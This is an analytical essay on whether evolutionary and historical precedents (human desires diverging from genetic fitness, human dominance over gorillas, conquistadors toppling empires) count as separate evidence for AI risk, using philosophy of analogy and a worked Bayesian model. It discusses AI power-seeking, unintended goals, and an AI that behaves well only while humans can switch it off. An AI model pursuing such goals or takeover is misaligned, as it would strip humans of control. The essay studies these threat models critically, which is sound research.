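# Do Evolutionary and Historical Analogies Count as Separate Evidence of AI Risk?

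## Which analogies are used in the case for AI risk, and what are they meant to show?

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from humanity. They expect this danger mainly from systems more capable than today's, so nobody can estimate it by counting past disasters of the same kind. They support their view partly with theoretical arguments, based on general claims about goals, optimization and power, and partly with precedents. Evolution selected for genetic success, but human desires diverged from it. Human abilities rose steeply as culture grew. Humans came to dominate other animals and outlasted the Neanderthals, and small Spanish forces, with local allies, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Each precedent serves as an analogy, in which a known case (the source) helps people judge an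 unknown one (the target, here advanced AI).

### The theoretical arguments

The best-known theoretical argument concerns power. Whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually achieve more of it by staying in operation, holding resources, gathering information and keeping its options open. For example, a machine built only to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone switches it off. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2008 and 2012. Philosophers call it instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists two further premises that lead from instrumental convergence to catastrophe. The first is that developers cannot be confident, before releasing a system, that they have trained the tendency out of it. The second is that an AI with superhuman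 abilities that valued power would be a catastrophic danger, for instance because it would succeed in getting power and humanity would lose it.

Philosophers dispute how much this establishes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the leading mathematical theorems establish this claim. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic, uses a formal model of choice and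 finds "at least an element of truth" in instrumental convergence. He doubts that it predicts much, because an observer who knows nothing of an agent's final goals often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

A different argument explains why an AI might have goals that nobody wanted. Developers do not write a modern system's goals into it directly. They choose a rule for scoring its behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's parameters until the scores are high. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, observed that more than one goal can earn the same scores. In their toy example, an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red.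 An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically there. In a new maze with a blue door and some other objects that are red, the agent that seeks red things will go to the wrong place just as skilfully. This is called inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The scoring rule can also be at fault. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered and learned to put a bucket over its head. He accepts that both kinds of failure occur. He replies that many of the examples depend on very simple systems, that none comes close to the severity the argument needs, and that language models understand instructions well enough not to interpret them in monstrous ways.

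The remaining argument is about speed. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a current version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* As AI systems take over more AI research, they act as extra researchers and produce better systems, which make the research workforce larger and faster. This loop faces diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps such as long training runs that extra researchers can't speed up. Whether the growing workforce outweighs diminishing returns depends on *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the work. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds its pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is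 above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's advance at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimates rest on limited data, the evidence on computing power is mixed, and Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off the loop. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers in the field remain divided on whether such an explosion is possible. Speed is not harmful in itself, but it matters to the case for risk because it would leave people less time to notice and correct a system's bad goals.

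Writers give these arguments different weight. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) builds a case from six premises. They start with the feasibility of capable systems that can plan, move on to the incentives to build them and the difficulty of giving them safe objectives, and end with the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He puts less weight than some on very rapid progress. He multiplied rough probabilities for the premises and got about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. He mentions no animals, extinct humans or conquerors in the six premises. He discusses humans' power over chimpanzees only as background, and calls the argument from it "suggestive, but far from airtight". So at least one careful version of the case does not need any precedent, which raises the question of what the precedents contribute.

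### The precedents

Evolution is the usual precedent for unintended goals. Natural selection favours organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness, meaning how well they spread copies of their heritable traits through their own offspring and those of their relatives. Yet it produced human beings, who mostly do not care about fitness. They care about food, sex, company and status, which tended to promote fitness in ancestral conditions. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this his central analogy in a 2022 post, *A central AI alignment problem*. He writes that our ape ancestors ate from hunger and mated for pleasure because they could not reason about fitness. Their descendants can, but they still eat and mate for the same reasons, and they have invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares uses the case to support his prediction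 of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general and its earlier good behaviour does not carry over. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares describe the things people chase as "at best messy proxies for reproductive fitness".

Soares also uses human history to argue that AI abilities could rise abruptly, with no slightly weaker rival in a position to contain them. Some people expect that before any small team built an AI able to threaten the world, a larger body such as a state would have a slightly weaker one and could keep the newcomer in check. Soares replies that there is only "one real example of intelligence being developed", and that in this example abilities rose sharply. Humans build machines that fly higher and faster and carry more than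 any animal can, without having been selected over generations for skill at engineering. Culture, by which people store what they learn and pass it on, explains much of this, and some of Soares's critics think it explains all of it.

The standard analogy for power is the relation between humans and other animals. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, note that an unarmed person has no chance against a tiger or a gorilla, yet the survival of both species depends entirely on what people decide. They attribute this largely to intelligence, and warn that humanity is about to create entities far more intelligent than itself. The philosopher Richard Ngo calls this line of thought the second species argument, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. Hendrycks and colleagues add that humans "helped drive species such as woolly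 mammoths and Neanderthals to extinction", often unintentionally, while pursuing other things. They conclude that AIs better able than people to control the environment might treat people with the same disregard, even without hating them. Neanderthals are an older case than gorillas and a closer one, because they were a kind of human, though archaeologists dispute why they disappeared.

In a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used three historical conquests as precedents for takeover from a small base. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within about two years the Aztec capital had fallen. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, against powers far richer than Portugal and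 in some battles better supplied with cannon. Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even when it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about its target, quarrels internally, and has only a moderate edge in technology and cunning. He is arguing against the assumption that an AI would need godlike technology to take over. He concludes only that such a takeover, in mildly favourable circumstances, "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think, and adds that the cases prove nothing about AI.

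Instrumental convergence is a claim about what an AI would try to do, whereas the precedents of the gorillas and the conquistadors bear mainly on whether it would succeed. These precedents are relevant to the last of Tarsney's premises, or to the later steps of Carlsmith's argument, where misbehaviour by some systems grows into the disempowerment of everyone. A critic could therefore accept everything Kokotajlo says about Cortés and still deny that any AI would seek power.

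### Possible, likely, and likely for a reason

People who cite a precedent may be making quite different claims. The weakest is that an outcome is possible, which one true case can show if that case resembles AI in the ways that matter. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only for this purpose. In a footnote they call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", say they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, and rely on other arguments for their case. Kokotajlo's conclusion is similarly modest. A proof of possibility is most useful to someone who thought the outcome impossible, and adds little if the reader already accepts that it might happen and wants to know how likely it is.

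A single striking case can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. To estimate how often a less capable group dies out after meeting a more capable one, a writer would have to compare the fate of the Neanderthals with other such meetings, including those in which both groups survived. Advocates of the AI analogies seldom do this. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, base a confident forecast on a thought experiment instead. They imagine a new human species that does not age, thinks 30% faster each year and can create adult offspring for a few thousand dollars, and say it seems clear that this species would come to have more influence over the future than existing humans.

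The most ambitious claim is that the outcome is likely for a stated reason, and that the same reason applies to AI. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so capable minds tend to develop similar abilities, but nothing comparable draws their goals towards the ones their makers intended. On this account, humans kept their old desires as they became more intelligent because intelligence puts no pressure on desires to change, and an AI would keep its unintended goals for the same reason. Here the human precedent is meant to show much more than that such an outcome is possible. But this use of the precedent is also very close to the theoretical argument about unintended goals, and a reader may fairly wonder whether the precedent supports that argument or depends on it.

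### Why independence matters

If two people saw a driver go through a red light from different corners of the junction, their statements together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Even if one turns out to have been looking the wrong way, the other's account still stands. If neither was there and both read about the accident in the same newspaper, the second person adds almost nothing to the first, however sincere and certain they both are, because a mistake by the reporter would make both wrong. Two passengers who watched through the same dirty bus window are better than one, but not as good as two people on different corners.

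Someone new to the case for AI risk may hear about instrumental convergence, then about apes and condoms, gorillas, Neanderthals and Cortés, and feel that five or six independent pieces of evidence agree. Suppose Thorstad is right that the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. If human dominance over gorillas would still give a reason to worry about more intelligent machines, it is separate evidence that advanced AI would be dangerous. If it is persuasive only to people who already believe that capable agents seek power, it just illustrates what the theoretical arguments already claim. The question is which of these describes the precedents from evolution and human history.

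## When is a fact about one system evidence about another?

Everyone in this debate accepts that people use contraception and that gorillas survive only because people let them. They disagree about whether such facts are evidence of what to expect from machines. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly with examples from physics, medicine and astronomy, and their work suggests how to test each precedent.

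### Why similarity is not enough

To argue from analogy is to conclude that a target has, or plausibly has, some feature because the source has it and the two are alike in other known respects. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that other planets had inhabitants because, like Earth, they go round the Sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the logician Susan Stebbing later found Reid's argument acceptable because its conclusion was so modest, whereas John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

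Good and bad arguments share this form. The philosopher John Norton lists several failures in *The Material Theory of Induction*. The "seas" on the Moon look like seas but hold no water. Light travels in waves, as sound does, so physicists wrongly inferred that it also needs a medium to travel through.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out such arguments as tables in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. The philosopher Paul Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, gives her simplest example, which someone might draw up when wondering whether there are people on the Moon:

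| | Earth (source) | Moon (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | spherical | spherical |
| Known difference | atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| Feature in question | humans | ? |

Hesse called the similarities and differences between the two systems, compared across each row, horizontal relations. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of a single system, usually as cause and effect. Earth and the Moon are both round, but air, not roundness, allows people to live on Earth, and the Moon has no air. The missing air is a disanalogy, a difference that bears on whether the conclusion carries over. In the gorilla precedent, the vertical question is whether intelligence or something else gave humans their control over other animals, and the horizontal question is whether an advanced AI would have whatever gave humans that control.

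Mill instead counted properties, in effect. He thought that if two things share nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 chance that they share any other property. But there is no settled way to count properties, and the person presenting an analogy chooses which ones to list. Some similarities even weaken the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes simple life on Mars slightly more plausible. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because cold makes life harder.

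### What connects the source to the target

Hesse wanted the relations within the source to be causal. This would have ruled out a prediction by Benjamin Franklin. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. He knew that attraction to pointed metal occurred together with the other twelve properties in the laboratory fluid, but he knew of no cause that connected them.

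Bartha therefore loosened the condition. He requires a clear connection, within the source, between the features it shares with the target and the feature being inferred. The connection can be a cause, a statistical pattern, an explanation or a mathematical proof. There must also be no known difference that would break the same connection in the target. For example, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge this guess, Bartha would list what the proof for rectangles relies on and check whether any of it is missing in three dimensions, rather than ask how much a box looks like a rectangle.

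Norton thinks that no general form, however detailed, can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks a particular fact about both systems justifies the inference, and this fact differs from case to case. His main example is Galileo, who in 1610 watched the edge of the sunlight move slowly across the Moon. Points of light appeared ahead of the edge, grew, and merged with it, just as the rising Sun lights mountain peaks on Earth while the plains below are still dark. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains, and used geometry to calculate that the highest rise about four miles. Norton argues that this inference depended mainly on the fact that straight rays of sunlight make the shadows in both places, and depended little on the Moon's general likeness to Earth. Galileo could equally have compared the Moon to a person's head turning in a room lit by a lantern, where the light catches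 the tip of the nose first.

People can judge an inference from one system to another by testing the fact it rests on. Engineers have done this with the Reynolds analogy, the idea that a fluid flowing through a pipe loses heat to the walls by the same process that slows it through friction. A simple equation relates the two rates, so engineers use friction, which is easier to measure, to estimate heat loss. Their measurements show that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but wrong for liquids and for smooth flow. Nobody can yet make the equivalent measurements on an AI far more capable than people. The evolutionary and historical analogies therefore depend on a linking assumption, the claim that one general mechanism governs both the precedent and AI, so that learning about one informs us about the other.

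Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts Norton's account of Galileo, who could rely on knowledge of light and shadow that did not come from comparing Earth with the Moon. But Bartha objects that scientists often use an analogy to look for a shared fact they do not yet know. In the nineteenth century, the physicists Stokes and Stoney suggested that atoms give off light at separate frequencies much as a tuning fork or a string gives off separate notes, and they expected the frequencies to form whole-number ratios. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, because that was the conclusion they hoped to reach. Many people found the idea plausible enough to pursue, but it was wrong.

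The AI precedents are more like the tuning fork than the lunar mountains. Galileo's readers already accepted that sunlight casts shadows, but people on different sides of the AI risk debate disagree about whether evolution and machine training share a mechanism that produces unintended goals.

The precedent can become redundant if someone establishes the linking assumption separately. Suppose someone had already shown that any process that selects minds for their performance gives them unintended goals. They could apply this rule directly to AI, and human evolution would add no further evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about a pattern of argument in Aristotle that goes from one case to a general rule and then to a new case.

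A rule can also imply that two systems are alike in some respect without specifying the details, which must then come from the source. If a used car's value depends only on its make, age, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then two cars that match on all of these are worth the same. But you still need to know the value of one to work out the value of the other. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that evolved minds and trained minds end up with similar goals, whatever those goals are. Nobody has established such a rule, and doing so would be at least as hard as justifying the original analogy.

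### Plausible, or more probable?

A good analogy may show only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound called meperidine, and their tails curved into an S shape, an effect previously seen only with morphine. This gave him a reason to test his guess that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects. The evidence that it was an effective painkiller came from those tests, on animals and then on people.

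Bartha argues that analogies can make a hypothesis plausible in this way but cannot confirm it. His argument uses the Bayesian account of evidence, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Let H be a hypothesis, E a piece of evidence and K everything else a person already knows. E confirms H if

P(H | E and K) > P(H | K),

where the vertical bar means "given". If the person already knew E, then E is part of K, so adding it again changes nothing and the two sides are equal. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. It seems to apply to most analogies, because people usually know the facts about the source before anyone makes the argument. Nobody needed Soares to tell them that condoms exist.

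One response, which Bartha accepts, is that analogies help people choose a starting probability for a new hypothesis, before any evidence comes in. Another is to let people revise their starting probabilities later, when an analogy makes them reconsider. But the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that anyone who follows a fixed rule for raising probabilities without new evidence can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. People can avoid this by having no rule, but then they have no guidance on how much an analogy should change their probabilities. A third response is to get new evidence by experimenting on the source of the analogy.

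Hesse was more hopeful about confirmation, though her view changed. Bartha finds her more optimistic in a 1964 paper and openly sceptical in her 1966 book. By 1974 she allowed that an analogy could sometimes confirm a hypothesis, provided the source and target shared a real property and did not merely obey similar equations.

For the AI precedents, this dispute matters less than it might seem. Someone who had overlooked a precedent would want to know how much it should change their mind, whether they call the change a better starting probability or an update on evidence. Evidence is also old only for people who have already taken it into account. A reader who had never noticed that human desires diverged from genetic fitness would learn something from the fact, and everyone would learn something if archaeologists discovered more about how the Neanderthals died out. So it makes sense to ask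 how likely a person would have thought an AI catastrophe was without the precedent, and how much the precedent should raise that estimate.

### A model from black-hole physics

Physicists have faced a similar problem with black holes. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off heat radiation, but the radiation from any known black hole would be far too weak to detect. In 1981 William Unruh pointed out that a fluid flowing faster than sound traps sound waves, much as a black hole traps light. The equations have the same form, so these "dumb holes" should give off similar radiation in the form of sound. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing the effect in a Bose-Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas whose atoms share one quantum state.

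In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019) use a Bayesian model to ask whether experiments on a gas support Hawking's prediction that black holes emit radiation. The problem of old evidence does not arise, because the experiments produce new evidence. But matching equations are not enough to make a result about the gas evidence about a black hole, because the equations might describe the gas correctly but not the black hole.

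Dardashti and colleagues base the connection on a weakness that the calculations share. Hawking's calculation involves waves so short that the theory behind it may not apply to them, and the calculations for fluids and cold gases have the same problem. Let X be the claim that the unknown physics at these tiny scales makes no significant difference to the radiation. If X is true, the calculations for both the gas and the black hole are more trustworthy. Observing the predicted radiation in the gas therefore makes X more probable, which makes it more probable that Hawking's model describes black holes correctly.

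Dardashti and colleagues prove that the experiment supports the black-hole model under certain conditions. X must make both the gas model and the black-hole model more probable, and the experimental result must be more likely if the gas model is right. X must also be neither certainly true nor certainly false before the experiment. In practice, physicists therefore need some grounds for X besides the matching equations, and a theoretical argument by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold provides them. But if these grounds already made physicists almost sure of X, they would learn little from the experiment.

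Success in more kinds of source adds more support, but only up to a limit. If M is the claim that the model describes black holes correctly, all the sources together can raise its probability by at most

(1 − P(X)) × (P(M | X) − P(M | not X)).

Experiments on other systems can remove doubts about X, but not doubts that concern only black holes. In the examples Dardashti and colleagues calculate, three or four successful experiments can bring the support close to its limit if X was more likely than not at the start.

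They also conclude that physicists learn less from a source whose physics they already understand well. Their proof assumes that X is more likely than not. Physicists have a better theory of Bose-Einstein condensates than of superfluid helium-3, so they would already expect to see the radiation in a condensate. Other things being equal, seeing it in helium would tell them more about black holes.

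### An example with numbers

We can apply the same model to the evolutionary precedent, using numbers invented for illustration. Let X be the claim that a general mechanism gives minds unintended goals whenever a process selects or trains them for performance. Let E be the fact that human desires diverged from what promotes genetic fitness, and let H be the hypothesis that advanced AI systems will have dangerous unintended goals.

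Someone who has not yet taken E into account might think X is as likely as not, so P(X) = 0.5. They give H a probability of 0.6 if X is true, because developers might still counteract the mechanism, and 0.2 if X is false, because AI systems might acquire bad goals for some other reason. Their starting probability for H is the average of the two, 0.40. They also think that if X is true, human desires were very likely to diverge from fitness, so P(E | X) = 0.9.

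How strongly the divergence of human desires from fitness (E) supports the existence of a general mechanism (X) depends on how likely E was without one. Human desires may have diverged from fitness for a reason peculiar to biological evolution. The likelihood ratio, P(E | X) divided by P(E | not X), measures how much more probable E is if X is true than if X is false.

| P(E \| not X) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of X after E | Probability of H after E |
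|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

For the middle row, the chance that X is true and E happens is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance that X is false and E happens is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The probability of X given E is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. The probability of H is then 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.44.

In the top row, E is certainly true, but it doesn't change the probability of H because E was just as likely with or without the mechanism. A historical case can be uninformative for the same reason if an advocate searched for one that fits, since the advocate may well have found one even if X is false.

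In this example, precedents cannot raise the probability of H above 0.6, which is its probability if X is certain. If each precedent had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and was independent of the others once we know whether X is true, two precedents would raise the probability of H to about 0.48, five to 0.55 and ten to 0.59. If the person had already been 95% sure of X, the probability of H would have started at 0.58, and precedents could have added at most 0.02.

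The general formula is

change in P(H) = (P(H | X) − P(H | not X)) × (P(X | E) − P(X)).

The first bracket is how much the mechanism matters for AI, and the second is how much we learn about the mechanism from the precedent. If either is zero, the precedent adds no evidence about AI risk. A critic of the evolution precedent can therefore argue that human desires have a special biological explanation, which shrinks the second bracket. The critic can also accept that the mechanism is general but argue that developers can prevent it from working in AI, which shrinks the first.

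### Does the model assume what it sets out to prove?

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019) argue in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that this kind of reasoning begs the question. Physicists want to know whether real black holes behave as Hawking's model predicts. Experiments on gases can show that anything the model describes correctly will radiate, but not that the model describes black holes correctly. By connecting X to black holes, Dardashti and colleagues already assume that black holes probably belong with the systems in the laboratory. Crowther and colleagues find it absurd that physicists could keep gaining confidence about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole".

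They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that anything organized in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of, perhaps even the whole population of China. A dualist thinks this is very unlikely. If every conscious human counted as a little more evidence for the functionalist's view, observing thousands of people would gradually make it more probable that the population of China is conscious. The dualist would rightly object that studying humans doesn't show whether the right organization is enough for consciousness.

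Defenders of the model can reply that it assumes much less than Crowther and colleagues suggest. It assumes only that Hawking's model is at least slightly more likely to be right about black holes if X is true, not that black holes radiate. Crowther and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the question is whether X has any connection to black holes at all, however weak. In the numerical example, having no connection would mean that P(H | X) equals P(H | not X), so nothing learned about human evolution would change the probability of H.

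This answer shows that the connection needs a justification, but not that the argument is circular. A person can accept that H is more likely if X is true and still find that E gives no support to H, as in the top row of the table. The limit on support also makes the growing confidence less absurd, because evidence from other systems can never remove doubts that concern only black holes. In the consciousness example, the dualist expects humans to be conscious whether or not functionalism is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and observing thousands of conscious humans would not change the probability of functionalism. The model therefore does not have the consequence that Crowther and colleagues draw from that example.

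Crowther and colleagues are still right that the source system cannot establish its own connection to the target. The history of evolution might make it more probable that a general mechanism exists, but it cannot show that the mechanism would affect a machine that people design, train and test. Reasons to believe it would must come from knowledge of AI systems or from a general theory of how minds acquire goals. If they come only from the theoretical arguments for AI risk, and those arguments fail, the evolutionary precedent cannot support its conclusion about AI.

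## Does the gap between human desires and genetic fitness show that AI systems will acquire unintended goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the common hope that developers can get a friendly AI by rewarding friendly behaviour for long enough in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use the gap between human desires and genetic fitness as a cautionary tale.

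### The argument at its strongest

Soares gave food as an example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, because sweet and fatty foods were good for them. Then people learned to make Oreos and Doritos, and the same taste led them to eat badly. What people pursued had always differed slightly from what helped them survive, and better technology widened the difference. Soares thinks the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't last either.

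Reproduction is the more direct example. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants never used their power to have thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, because parents care about their children and not about DNA. They argue that an AI that cared about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent things that are to kindness what contraception is to reproduction.

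These examples show a gap in humans but don't explain why we should expect one in a machine. Hubinger and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on biology. Suppose a child cared only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, it would have to work out that the injury would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain can skip this calculation and use its brain for planning. Any learning system in a complicated environment could save effort in the same way, as long as pursuing the substitute goal, or proxy, reliably achieves the real one during training. Complicated environments also contain more proxies to choose from.

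Hubinger and colleagues add that proxies are likely to come first. Knowing how food leads to descendants is useless to an animal that can't find food. A process that improves a system in small steps will therefore tend to produce something good at finding food before it produces anything that seeks food in order to have descendants.

The strongest version of the argument describes a mechanism and offers human evolution as an example of it. Training reinforces any goal that works during training, and proxies that are easy to learn usually do. Once the system is capable enough to change its surroundings, pursuing a proxy may no longer lead to its target.

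### What biologists know about the gap

Evolutionary psychologists describe organisms as adaptation executers rather than fitness maximizers. A fitness maximizer would work out what would leave it the most descendants in each new situation, and do that. An adaptation executer acts on tendencies that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not those tendencies still help it reproduce. The two behave alike in a stable environment, so they are easiest to tell apart in a new one, such as a rich country with schools, wages and contraception.

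Low birth rates in rich countries may not show that people's desires conflict with their genetic fitness, because having fewer children could leave more descendants in the long run. Parents with two well-fed, well-educated children might end up with more great-grandchildren than parents with six poor ones. There is some evidence of such a trade-off before industrialization. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found that when women had more children, those children did less well. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in industrial societies do not maximize their fitness, and that many early studies of whether low fertility could increase long-term fitness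 were theoretical.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea with Swedish records in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They took 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and traced their descendants to the end of 2009, by which time almost all of their grandchildren had been born. They estimated each person's long-term fitness by adding up the children that each living descendant could still expect to have, weighted by relatedness (a half for a child's future children, a quarter for a grandchild's, and so on).

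Goodman and colleagues found that fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children, with no levelling off among the largest families, for people from both higher and lower social classes. If small families led to more descendants in later generations, fitness would have been highest among people with a moderate number of children. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximized their fitness.

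Small families did bring social success. People who grew up with at most one sibling had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more children. They were also more likely to go to university and earned more. Some of these advantages lasted into their grandchildren's generation. Yet people from the largest families had slightly higher long-term fitness, by 0.12 of a standard deviation. The study covers one part of one country, has no genetic data, and assumes that 2009 birth and death rates will continue. But shorter studies in other rich countries had also found that people from larger families did not have fewer children themselves.

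The gap exists, at least in the rich societies that biologists have studied most closely, but biologists are less sure why. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several hypotheses about how low fertility began. One is that contraception lowered fertility by separating sex from reproduction. Another comes from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, who thinks people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to limit their families when children get in the way, because in the past wealth and status usually led to more surviving children. In a modern economy, a parent can spend almost without limit on a child's education, and nearly all children survive anyway, so the same desires now lead to small families. On either account, low fertility does not increase fitness, and people are acting on desires that used to serve it better.

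### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, objects that evolution never aimed at fitness in the way that a developer aims at a goal. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for light colour. Each copy of the gene for light colour leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for dark colour leaves 32.5. These numbers are the genes' fitness, but the breeder was aiming for light moths rather than for fitness, and the numbers only measure how strongly the breeder favoured light colour.

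In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Dark moths did better when soot blackened English cities, and light moths did better again when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a poison and an antidote to it. Once all their surviving rivals have the antidote, the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then wasteful too, and once it is gone, the poison becomes useful again. Sotala argues that a developer who trains an AI to classify pictures does not keep reversing the aim in this way. He would therefore expect the AI to keep its goal more reliably than humans kept theirs.

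A commenter called leogao replies that shifting targets are common in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. When the Go program AlphaGo was training, a tactic might win against weak opponents, then lose once they had learned to defend against it. Sotala answers that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection favoured opposite traits in the bacteria at different times. But the poison spread when it helped bacteria survive and reproduce, and disappeared when it did not. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, much as winning explains AlphaGo's changes of tactics, so leogao has the stronger argument.

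Sotala's distinction fails to separate evolution from AI training for another reason. A different commenter on his post points out that in common forms of reinforcement learning, the reward also only sets how strongly the system's recent actions are reinforced. The commenter recommends predicting an AI's behaviour from the actions that training reinforced, not from the abstract goal the developers had in mind.

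Sotala's other objection is similar. He argues that people still want most of the things that selection made them want. They want to have children and look after them, as well as to have sex, and they have always weighed children against other things. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception. Sotala cites field research among the Ayoreo of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide, and a 2022 survey in which 78% of people either had children or wanted them. A critic of his post replies that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. The critic adds that birth rates change greatly wherever contraception arrives.

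Leogao agrees that human desires have not changed much, but says the argument for inner misalignment never depended on such a change. The same desires now have different consequences. By analogy, an AI might please people only because they can switch it off if it doesn't. Once nobody could switch it off, the same goal would lead to different behaviour, so the AI could become dangerous without acquiring a new goal.

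In reply, Sotala distinguishes two claims that he thinks people often confuse. He accepts that a goal can persist after it stops serving its purpose, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but he denies that human history gives strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognizable. Leogao points out that ancient human desires have led people to do very new things, such as eradicating smallpox. Sotala answers that ancient people also hated disease and would have understood and celebrated its eradication. He thinks people would generally be happy with the results if AI systems extended their goals in a similar way. But this would help only if training had given the AI roughly the right goals in the first place.

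### Could a genome specify the goal at all?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) makes the more damaging objection that natural selection changes genomes, while AI training adjusts the mind itself. A genome contains instructions for growing a brain, which then learns most of what it knows. To produce people who cared only about fitness, a genome would have to give every adult a highly abstract goal, regardless of experience. The post argues that this is impossible, so it is no surprise that evolution failed to do it. Developers would be in evolution's position if they chose only the layout of a neural network and the settings of its learning algorithm, then hoped that the right goals emerged, but nobody is trying to build a safe AI that way.

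Hubinger and colleagues noticed this difference themselves. Early humans could not discover DNA, or its connection to their behaviour, through their senses. To care about genetic fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of it, and encoding that model in the genome would have taken much more room than encoding feelings about food and pain.

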